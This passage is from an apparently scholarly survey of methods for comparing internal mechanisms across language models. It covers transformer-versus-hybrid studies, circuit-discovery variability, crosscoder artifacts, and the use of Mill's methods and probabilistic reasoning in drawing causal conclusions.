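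None of these adjustments accounts for chance differences between training runs, because each architecture has only one large pretraining run. Two mid-training runs of Olmo 3 32B, which started from the same pretrained model, differed by 1.3 points in mathematics. Separate pretraining runs could differ by more. The lead of 1.4 points in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about architecture, even apart from the merging.

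Even when two models differ in only one type of layer, there can be several explanations for why one does better. Gated DeltaNet layers differ from windowed attention in what they can compute, how much they remember and how stable they are in training. Merrill and colleagues favour the first of these as the explanation. They use a variant of the layer that can, in theory, keep track of a changing situation in ways that a transformer cannot, such as following which cup hides the ball in a shell game. But in smaller runs, models without this extension improved with scale in much the same way, and the team acknowledges that this may conflict with the theory. The hybrid also had fewer sudden spikes during training, so stability is another possible explanation.

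### Comparing the pair token by token

An average score can hide differences that would help to choose between explanations. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave the two Olmo models the same passages and compared how well they predicted each token. For token $i$, the gap is

$$\Delta_i = \ell_i^{\mathrm{Tr}} - \ell_i^{\mathrm{Hyb}}$$

where $\ell_i^{\mathrm{Tr}}$ and $\ell_i^{\mathrm{Hyb}}$ are the losses of the transformer and the hybrid. Each loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A positive gap favours the hybrid. The average gap was 0.032, which means that the hybrid typically gave the correct token about 3% more probability.

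In prose, the advantage averaged 0.038 for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 for function words, such as prepositions and pronouns. It was also larger for opening brackets than for closing ones, and it almost disappeared where the text repeated a long sequence of words from earlier. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrence helps a model follow the people, objects and events in a text, while attention is already good at copying and matching brackets.

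They also wrote artificial passages to test this. Some describe two people with different attributes, continue with filler text, and end with a question about which person has a particular attribute. The hybrid did better on these. Others open a bracket or an HTML tag that the model has to close up to 1,024 tokens later, and the transformer did better on these at every distance.

The remaining differences between the models could also explain some of these results. Better training data would probably also help most with content words, which depend more on knowledge of the world. Long repetitions are easy for both models, so a model that was better overall could do only slightly better on them. The tests with closing brackets are harder to explain in this way, because a model that was better overall should not do worse on them. They are the best evidence here that the two architectures have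 different strengths, although chance or the missing positional encoding might still be responsible.

Most of the token-level results come from the final released models, so they include the effects of every difference in the table above. Li and Merrill partly address this by comparing 30 pairs of checkpoints from matching points in training. In every pair, the hybrid's advantage was larger on selected content words that did not repeat earlier text than on all tokens. A late change such as removing the positional encoding is unlikely to have produced a pattern that was present throughout, but the data mix differed from the start and could have produced it.

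The main analysis covers 62 million tokens in 7,954 sequences of text, but its confidence intervals reflect only variation between texts, not between training runs.

### A pair with more differences

Li and Merrill repeated the analysis on two NVIDIA models of about 8 billion parameters, a transformer and a hybrid that uses Mamba-2 layers. They put this pair in an appendix because more of the architecture differs between the two models. The models normalise their internal values differently, arrange attention differently, and use different activation functions in the blocks that process each token separately. Only the transformer has a positional encoding.

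The NVIDIA models, though, are more closely matched in training than the Olmo models. NVIDIA reports that both were trained on the same data with the same settings, for 3.5 trillion tokens each. Neither pair is closer in every respect, so the better choice depends on which rival explanation most worries the researcher.

The same three patterns appeared in ordinary text. The hybrid's advantage was 0.010 larger for content words than for function words. It was larger for opening than for closing brackets in all seven kinds of text, though the confidence interval excluded zero in only four. It fell from 0.025 on single repeated tokens to 0.0004 on repeated sequences of 16 tokens.

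Combining the two designs narrows the alternative explanations. The difference in data cannot explain the patterns in the NVIDIA pair, and NVIDIA's change of activation function cannot explain them in the Olmo pair, so a single alternative explanation would have to apply to both. Positional encoding is one candidate, since both final hybrids lack it, but the Olmo checkpoints make it less likely. Another is that both hybrids are better at predicting text, for whatever reason. Li and Merrill conclude that the patterns hold across model families, but not that recurrence alone causes them, which seems right.

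### Models that are not independent cases

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence if they have a common source. Anthropologists know this as Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor compared marriage customs among some 350 peoples and drew conclusions from which customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. If several peoples had inherited a set of customs from common ancestors, or copied it from their neighbours, then it had arisen only once, and counting each people separately would exaggerate the evidence.

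Developers often take one pretrained model and train it further into several versions, such as one for conversation and one for mathematics. If ten models trained from Llama-3.1-8B all have an important retrieval head in the same position, the obvious explanation is that they inherited it. The head would then have formed in one pretraining run, so the ten models are close to a single case as evidence for a claim about what training produces.

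Models can also acquire the same features from shared training text. *Olmo 3* reports that OLMo 2 Instruct 32B wrote exercises for the long-document data. Olmo Hybrid later trained on data from the same collection, and the models in *ArchSpace* trained on about 10 billion tokens from that collection. If all of these models searched long documents in the same way, the exercises might be the reason.

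Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), links models more closely. Llamba, for example, is a recurrent model distilled from Llama. If Llamba works like Llama internally, that may show that a recurrent network can carry out Llama's mechanism, but it does not show that the network would have developed the mechanism without a teacher. Two students of the same teacher are not independent of each other either, even if different laboratories trained them.

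A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much this can matter. If the results of any two models in a group of $n$ have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8. Adding more models from the same group never raises it above 2. In practice nobody knows the correlation for most groups of models, but the formula explains why a long list of related models can add so little.

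Common sources are an advantage in most-similar design, although they are a problem when a researcher argues from similarities, as in most-different design. The data that two models share cannot by itself explain a difference between them, so it would have been better to train Olmo Hybrid on exactly the same mix as Olmo 3. A researcher can therefore look for differences within families of related models, then check whether the same differences appear in families with separate origins. Counted by family, the four Olmo and NVIDIA models provide two cases of replacing attention with recurrence.

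## Deciding whether two models use the same mechanism

Whether two models use the same mechanism can depend on how a researcher defines "the same mechanism". Bick and colleagues found that Llama and Falcon-Mamba both rely on a few retrieval components, but that these focus more sharply in Llama. Two readers could accept this finding and still disagree about whether the models share a mechanism. A researcher who chooses a definition only after seeing the results can pick whichever one suits the conclusion.

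### Five ways for components to correspond

Trott borrows an approach from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by their function, timing and connections even though no two brains are wired identically. Trott proposes five ways in which components of two language models might correspond. The table illustrates them with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. After "A B C A", for example, an induction head predicts B.

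| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both models have induction heads |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | Induction heads appear in both after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where it is | They are about halfway through the layers in both |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | In both, they use the output of heads that attend to the previous token |
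| Configurational | Its geometry | In both, their weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott holds that two components must at least share a function to count as the same, and argues that induction heads also tend to match in timing, relative position and relations. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 22 in one model to do the same thing as head 22 in another. When Trott tested a simpler type of head across Pythia seeds, the heads were more similar in when they appeared than in where they appeared.

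Some of these axes are hard to use when the architectures differ. Two models with weights of different shapes have no common weight space in which to compare them. Comparing positions can also mislead, as with Olmo Hybrid, which has attention in only one layer out of four, so its attention heads cannot appear in the other three however it is trained.

The causal claim determines which similarities between the models matter. Bick and colleagues argue that diffuse focus lowers Falcon-Mamba's scores, so they need to compare how sharply the components focus, not just show that the components do the same job.

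### Clock and pizza

Two models can also match at one level of description and differ at another. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed number called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two algorithms that small networks appear to use for modular addition. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.

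The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15 degrees and 0.26 of the radius from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, the midpoint is at 195 degrees and 0.97 of the radius. Doubling 195 gives 390, which is the same angle as 30. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on.

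This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the answer is 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Networks reduce such errors by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle may be close together on another.

The two algorithms predict different scores for each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ with modulus $p$:

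$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained with a modulus of 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. For each network, they measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs with the same gap between $a$ and $b$, as a fraction of its variation among all pairs. This fraction was 0.17 for a typical network with constant attention, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one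 circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

They then trained networks with intermediate kinds of attention and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention became more like the ordinary kind. A plausible reason is that the clock algorithm has to multiply values derived from the two numbers, which ordinary attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values. The experiment seemed to be good evidence that architecture affects which algorithm a network learns, although only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

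McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. Take 10 + 3 with a modulus of 12 again:

- Divided by 3, the numbers leave remainders of 1 and 0, so the answer must leave 1. The candidates are 1, 4, 7 and 10.
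- Divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the answer must again leave 1. The candidates are 1, 5 and 9.
- Only 1 is on both lists.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version of that method. Each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one of the circles, and the correct answer is the number that best fits the neurons on all the circles. The number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. On this account, the clock and pizza algorithms both narrow down the candidates and differ only in how they carry out the calculation.

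Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, then questioned whether clock and pizza networks differ even at a more detailed level. They took one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the inputs to all the neurons that use a given circle. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of their variation. In a network without attention that received the two numbers side by side, the corresponding inputs needed four dimensions and formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

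Whether these networks match depends on what the researcher compares. The clock and pizza networks differ in the pattern of their final scores but match in the geometry of their neurons' inputs. The side-by-side network differs from both in geometry, yet all three fit the abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues seriously weaken the claim that the type of attention produces a separate algorithm. They do not explain why the final scores differed, but the difference might come from how later parts of the networks combine similar inputs.

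A description of a mechanism can be too abstract or too detailed to be useful for comparing networks. "Performs modular addition" describes every network that gets these sums right, while a description that specifies the exact weights would never match two networks trained from different starting points. A useful definition lies between these extremes and should exclude some networks that perform the task well.

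### Many perfect explanations of one network

Researchers who agree on a definition of a mechanism may still be unable to measure it reliably. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of interpretability pick out a single explanation, a property called identifiability. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

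A search of one XOR network found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A second search, which started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it could be running, found 159 perfect mappings. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

Méloux and colleagues also consider that an explanation may be good enough if it lets researchers predict and control the network, even when other explanations would do equally well. That is a reasonable defence of a claim about one model, but it does not help with comparisons. If one network has 85 perfect circuits, a researcher could find different circuits in two identical copies of it.

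Something similar happens in a much larger model. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) examines how Mamba models handle boundary tokens, such as the start of a text, where the gate that controls writing to the state takes unusually high values. In Mamba-2, channels are grouped into heads that share a gate. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers found 254 heads whose gates responded specifically to the start of a text. Disabling these heads damaged the model considerably, and its score on a test of finding a fact in a long passage fell from 30 out of 30 to zero. But a second set of heads, chosen by the overall strength of their response, shared only 13 heads with the first, and disabling it did at least as much damage to predictions near the start of a text. A researcher who had found only one of these sets could easily have mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

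### How much the choice of method matters

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much circuits vary when only the analysis changes. Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In this task, the right continuation of "Anna and Tom were in the park, and Tom threw the ball to" is "Anna". Mahale varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the type of ablation, the measure of success and the sample of prompts, using only options from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

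In half of all pairs of circuits, 4% or less of the connections found in either circuit were in both. Mahale also converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how many components took part. The statements disagreed for 73% of pairs. The early layers contributed most in about 48% of the circuits, and the late layers in 44%.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections can share at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, and about 18% of the pairs combined these two sizes. The circuits that pointed to early layers were also mostly large, and those that pointed to late layers were mostly small. Among circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. The 27% average includes very large circuits, which all received the same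 description. Among circuits of 10 connections, the rate was 45%.

Different circuits might still carry out the same computation. Mahale checked whether the circuits answered the same prompts correctly and found that agreement was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many of them were poor explanations. But agreement was close to chance at every size. Even circuits with about 95% accuracy made their few errors on different prompts.

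Mahale studied one model and one task, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, two researchers who use different methods on two models should expect to find different circuits even if the models are identical. Standardising one choice would not be enough, because even standardising the measure of success, which had the largest influence on the statements, reduced disagreement only from 73% to 59%.

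### Many circuits for one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the method fixed and changed only the inputs. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the text. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition with a natural mix. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

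The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were usually larger. But they also differed within bands. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. So nearly all of the difference between circuits from different bands came from repeating the extraction on new words of similar frequency.

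To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added those found in only one. If the connections found only for rare words served rare words specifically, adding them should help most with rare words. But in Pythia-1.4B, the added connections helped the other conditions 97% as much as their own. In the smallest model, which was poor at the task, the figure was 81%. They call this phantom specialization because the circuits look specialised but the computation does not.

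A test might find no difference because it is insensitive. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or giving a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. The tests that had found no difference for word frequency detected this one. This makes the negative result more convincing, although the tests could not detect specialisation inside a single component.

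### Several mechanisms within one task

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) presents evidence of the opposite problem, in which researchers mistake several mechanisms for one. Rai et al. wrote variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. Using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another.

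They measured this by faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen using questions about the first object. It had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

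They also showed that high faithfulness can hide such differences. In Llama, a circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it combined two mechanisms rather than using a new, general one.

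These results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the structure of a copying task unchanged, while asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require a different way of searching. The strongest evidence for several mechanisms comes from the 7 pairs where transfer failed in both directions. When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. Some of these failures could be noise from the discovery process, because Rai and colleagues set their threshold for failure by resampling the test prompts, not by finding the circuits again from new prompts.

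In both studies, overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits use the same mechanism. Among the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was 54% when circuits transferred in both directions and 55% when they transferred in only one. The Pythia-1.4B circuits overlapped much less, yet the connections they didn't share helped almost equally with every kind of word. Testing a circuit on the other inputs is therefore much more informative than counting shared connections.

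### Comparing models without describing their mechanisms

A researcher comparing two different models usually can't count shared connections anyway, because the connections of one model have no counterparts in the other. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that avoids this problem and does not require a description of either mechanism. They define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test approximates this definition as follows:

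1. Find the circuit for the task in each model.
2. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave the algorithm intact.
3. Run the models and variants on the same inputs and record their internal activity.
4. Measure the distance between two networks by how poorly a linear transformation converts the activity of each into that of the other.
5. Check whether model A is at least as close to its own variant as to model B, and whether model B is at least as close to its own variant as to model A. Each "yes" scores one point.
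6. Repeat this with $n$ sets of variants and add up the points to get $s$.

The result, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models use the same algorithm, each check should be roughly a coin toss, so $s/n$ and congruity are both about 1. If they use different algorithms, each model should nearly always be closer to its own variant, so $s/n$ approaches 2 and congruity approaches 0. With 100 sets of variants, for example, a total of 110 points gives a congruity of 0.90 and a total of 190 gives 0.10.

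Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They hand-coded six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They then generated 100 networks with varying architectures for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting algorithms and those that look for duplicates, so congruity seems to reflect degrees of similarity.

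Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits those findings. But models in the same family also share training data and many design details, which could make their activity similar regardless of the algorithm. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why.

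The test also depends on the circuits found in the first step. If a circuit leaves out components that the model uses, changing those components may alter the algorithm. Any problem with circuit discovery can therefore affect the result.

Unequal performance is another difficulty, as one of Sun and Toneva's theorems makes clear. If $\varepsilon$ is a limit on how far apart the two algorithms are, and $d$ is the distance between the models' internal activity, then

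$$\varepsilon \geq \frac{d - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1}$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ measure how poorly a linear map connects each model's activity to its output, $\Delta$ is a limit on the difference between the models' outputs, and $L$ measures how strongly small changes in a circuit affect the activity. When the outputs differ greatly, $\Delta$ can cancel out $d$, and the theorem no longer implies that the algorithms differ. This could happen with a transformer and a state-space model that have very different retrieval scores, so it is better to compare them on prompts that both answer well.

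### Features that seem to belong to one model

Researchers can also compare models by their features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A crosscoder is a small network that learns one set of features for two models. It gives each feature a strength on each token and a separate direction in each model, and it is trained to reconstruct both models' activity from a few features at a time. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one model, researchers usually conclude that only the other model has that feature.

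In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the version trained for conversation. Training a standard crosscoder includes a penalty for each active feature, which keeps the number of active features low. The penalty is proportional to the feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, and it can create false differences between the models in two ways.

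One is that it can erase a feature that is weak in one model. Suppose that a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activity and 0.3 to the base model's. With the feature's strength fixed at 1, the crosscoder chooses lengths $r_c$ and $r_b$, neither below zero, to minimise

$$(1 - r_c)^2 + (0.3 - r_b)^2 + 0.8(r_c + r_b)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the last is the penalty, with an invented weight of 0.8. The total is lowest at 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature therefore appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has it at nearly a third of the chat model's strength.

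The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into separate features, one for each model. A shared feature with a length of 1 in both models has a penalty of 2, the same as the total for two features that each have a length of 1 in one model. Training therefore does little to favor the shared feature, and a researcher who looks at either separate feature will think it belongs to a single model.

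Minder and colleagues detect these errors by calculating how strongly the direction of an apparently chat-only feature is present in each model's activity. If it is almost as strong in the base model, the chat-only label is wrong. They also propose a different training method, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of tokens and drops the penalty on length. Without that penalty, training no longer pushes weak directions towards zero. The fixed number discourages splitting a concept into two features, because that uses two places instead of one. BatchTopK greatly reduced both kinds of error in the Gemma comparison, but individual features are still worth checking, especially if a conclusion depends on one being absent from a model.

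### A procedure for comparing mechanisms

These findings suggest four precautions:

1. **Use one definition.** Before looking at the results, state which correspondence matters, at what level of description, and what result would count as a difference. For the comparison of Llama and Falcon-Mamba, this could be how much of its weight a retrieval component gives to the correct entry in a dictionary.
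2. **Use one discovery method.** Apply the same type of ablation, measure of success and rule for circuit size to both models. If there are several reasonable options, repeat the whole comparison with each, so that any change affects both models.
3. **Match the inputs.** Give both models the same prompts, and check that they split the important words into tokens in similar ways. Analyse different kinds of prompt separately, because a mixture can combine several mechanisms into one circuit.
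4. **Measure disagreement within each model.** Repeat the discovery on several fresh samples of prompts, then compare the difference between the models with the differences between repeats. Mill's methods, as Lieberson objected, assume that there is no measurement error, so this has to come before any reasoning from agreement or difference.

An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose a researcher counts how many heads each model needs to keep 90% of its accuracy on a retrieval task, using five samples of prompts. The transformer needs 12, 19, 15, 22 and 17 heads, and the state-space model needs 21, 16, 27, 19 and 22. From the first sample alone, the researcher might conclude that the state-space model spreads the computation over more heads, but the second sample suggests the opposite. The averages are 17 and 21, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2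 to 10, so these repeats do not establish a difference even between these two models.

Repeating the discovery can also improve the circuits. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that it selects consistently. They can then guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples would not change the selected components. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than those from the standard method, with equal or better accuracy. The guarantee does not cover changes to the discovery method or ablation, so researchers still have to keep those the same for both models.

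## Reasoning from agreement and difference with Mill's methods

A researcher who has measured a mechanism the same way in several models can put the results in a table, with a row for each model showing which suspected causes it has and whether it has the mechanism. Mill's methods are rules for ruling out suspected causes using such a table. Mill distrusted them for comparing nations, but interpretability researchers often reason this way, usually without naming the method.

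### The five methods

In the invented examples below, the outcome is a sharply focused retrieval component. The suspected causes are attention layers, positional encoding and computer code in the training data.

The **method of agreement** compares cases that share the outcome and looks for the one circumstance they all have in common.

| Model | Attention layers | Positional encoding | Code in data | Sharp focus |
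|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Models A and B both have the outcome, but B lacks positional encoding and A lacks code, so the method of agreement eliminates both features. Attention layers are the only candidate left in the table, but the table omits other features the models share. For example, both models learned to predict the next token, and this comparison doesn't rule that out as the cause.

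The **method of difference** compares a case where the outcome occurs with a case where it doesn't, when the two cases otherwise differ in only one respect.

| Model | Attention layers | Positional encoding | Code in data | Sharp focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Model D has positional encoding and code but lacks the outcome, so those two features are not enough to produce it. Mill concludes only that the remaining feature is the cause "or an indispensable part of the cause". For example, attention layers might produce the outcome only in combination with code. Most-similar systems design is a looser version of this method, and it depends on Seawright's condition that the two cases would have matched without the suspected cause.

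The **joint method of agreement and difference** applies the method of agreement twice, once to cases with the outcome and once to cases without it.

| Model | Attention layers | Positional encoding | Code in data | Sharp focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | No | No |

Models A and B share only attention layers, and models D and E share only the lack of them, so the joint method again eliminates positional encoding and code. But no two of these models differ in attention layers alone. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, complains that researchers often use the joint method but call it the method of difference. One example is Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which compares the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions with countries that had none. A comparison of two transformers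 with two state-space models, each from a different developer, would also use the joint method.

The **method of residues** subtracts the effects of known causes and attributes what is left to the remaining one.

| Model | Attention layers | Better data | Extra parameters | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Yes | Yes | Yes | 82% |
| G | No | No | No | 70% |

Suppose earlier experiments show that the better data add 5 points and the extra parameters add 2. Using this method, the researcher subtracts these 7 points from the 12-point gap and attributes the remaining 5 to attention layers. Those 5 points also include the effect of any difference the researcher failed to list, and the subtraction is valid only if the effects are additive.

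The **method of concomitant variation** looks for a cause whose amount changes along with the amount of the outcome.

| Model | Layers with attention | Positional encoding | Code in data | Weight on correct entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 in 8 | Yes | 10% | 0.35 |
| I | 1 in 4 | Yes | 5% | 0.50 |
| J | 1 in 2 | Yes | 10% | 0.70 |

Positional encoding is the same in all three models, so it cannot explain why the weights differ. Models H and J have equal amounts of code but very different weights, so code alone cannot explain the difference either. Mill concluded only that two quantities that vary together have some causal connection. Developers who use more attention layers might also change something else, and that other change could sharpen the focus.

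### Lieberson's four assumptions

Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, identified four assumptions behind using agreement and difference with a few cases: causes are deterministic, measurements contain no errors, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. Lieberson thought the methods required these assumptions, but that they were unrealistic for most social processes.

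They are often unrealistic for neural networks too. Each row of the table describes an invented case in which one assumption is false.

| Assumption | The truth | What the researcher finds | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Attention layers raise the chance of sharp focus from 20% to 80% | Sharp focus in the one state-space model but not in the one transformer | Attention layers prevent sharp focus |
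| No measurement error | A transformer and a state-space model both have sharp focus | Sharp focus only in the transformer, because the discovery method misses it in the other model | Sharp focus requires attention layers |
| One cause | Attention layers are enough, and so are short convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens | Sharp focus in a transformer without convolutions and in a state-space model with them | Neither feature is a cause |
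| No interaction | Attention layers produce sharp focus only if the data include code | No sharp focus in a transformer or a state-space model, both trained without code | Attention layers make no difference |

Milder bad luck than in the first row is common. With one training run per architecture, only the transformer has sharp focus in 64% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.8). The models match in 32%, which suggests that attention layers have no effect, and the result is reversed in 4%. So even a large real effect gives a misleading table in more than a third of such comparisons.

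Sekhon points out that measurement error is enough to make Mill's methods fail even if the true relationship has no exceptions, because the measured relationship will have some. Mahale's circuits varied so much with the method of analysis that a "yes" or "no" in one of these tables may well be wrong.

### Comparing conditional probabilities

Sekhon's remedy is to stop eliminating causes because of single exceptions and to compare two probabilities instead:

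$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{cause}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no cause})$$

Both probabilities have to refer to cases with the same relevant background conditions. Mill made a similar point about the weather in England, where he wrote that westerly winds blow about twice as often as easterly ones. If it also rains twice as often with a westerly wind as with an easterly one, that is no evidence of a connection between rain and wind direction. Likewise, if nine out of ten known retrieval heads come from transformers, the reason may be that nine out of ten of the models examined were transformers.

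Sekhon's main example is a dispute over the claim in Skocpol's book that foreign threats contributed to revolutions. Barbara Geddes tested this claim on nine Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol's theory required. Geddes counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory, and allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Revolution followed only one of eight such defeats, in Bolivia. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat.

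By Mill's rules, these cases eliminate foreign threat as the cause, since it was neither sufficient for revolution nor necessary. Geddes concluded that a wider choice of cases would have led Skocpol to a different view. But Geddes had not calculated how often revolutions happened without a defeat. Sekhon did so by dividing the years without a defeat or a revolution into 20-year periods:

| | Revolutions | Periods without revolution | Probability of revolution |
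|---|---|---|---|
| After a defeat | 1 | 7 | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| No defeat, counting four countries | 2 | 34.2 | 1/18.1, or 5.5% |
| No defeat, counting all nine countries | 2 | 66.9 | 1/34.4, or 2.9% |

On these figures, revolution was between two and four times as likely after a defeat, so the evidence that seemed to refute Skocpol's theory weakly supports it. Even if the three revolutions had fallen at random among the 44 or so periods in the smaller count, at least one would still have followed a defeat 46% of the time. Sekhon also warns that a difference in probabilities need not be causal. Weak states may attract invaders and also be prone to revolution.

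Suppose a researcher trains ten neural networks with attention layers and ten without, all on the same data. Sharp focus appears in seven of the first group and two of the second. Mill's rules eliminate attention layers as a cause, because three models have them without sharp focus and two have sharp focus without them. Yet the difference in rates, 70% against 20%, suggests that attention layers make sharp focus more likely. If they made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 3.5% of the time.

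With only one run per architecture, each estimated probability of the outcome must be 0 or 1, so the comparison looks deterministic even if the cause is probabilistic.

### Replies from comparative researchers

Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, argue that these critics misunderstand the goal of comparing a few countries. Statistical research estimates average effects over many cases, while comparative-historical research explains particular outcomes and usually looks for necessary or sufficient causes. One or two cases can be enough to refute a claim that a cause is necessary or sufficient, but not to confirm it. Falcon-Mamba, for example, refuted the claim that retrieval components require attention layers.

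Confirmation takes more cases, but perhaps not many. Mahoney and Terrie cite a calculation by Douglas Dion in which five cases can give 95% confidence that a cause is necessary. Suppose that two hypotheses start out equally likely. On one, every model with the outcome must have a certain feature. On the other, half of them have it by coincidence. If five independent models with the outcome all have the feature, the probability that it is necessary is

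$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5^5} \approx 0.97$$

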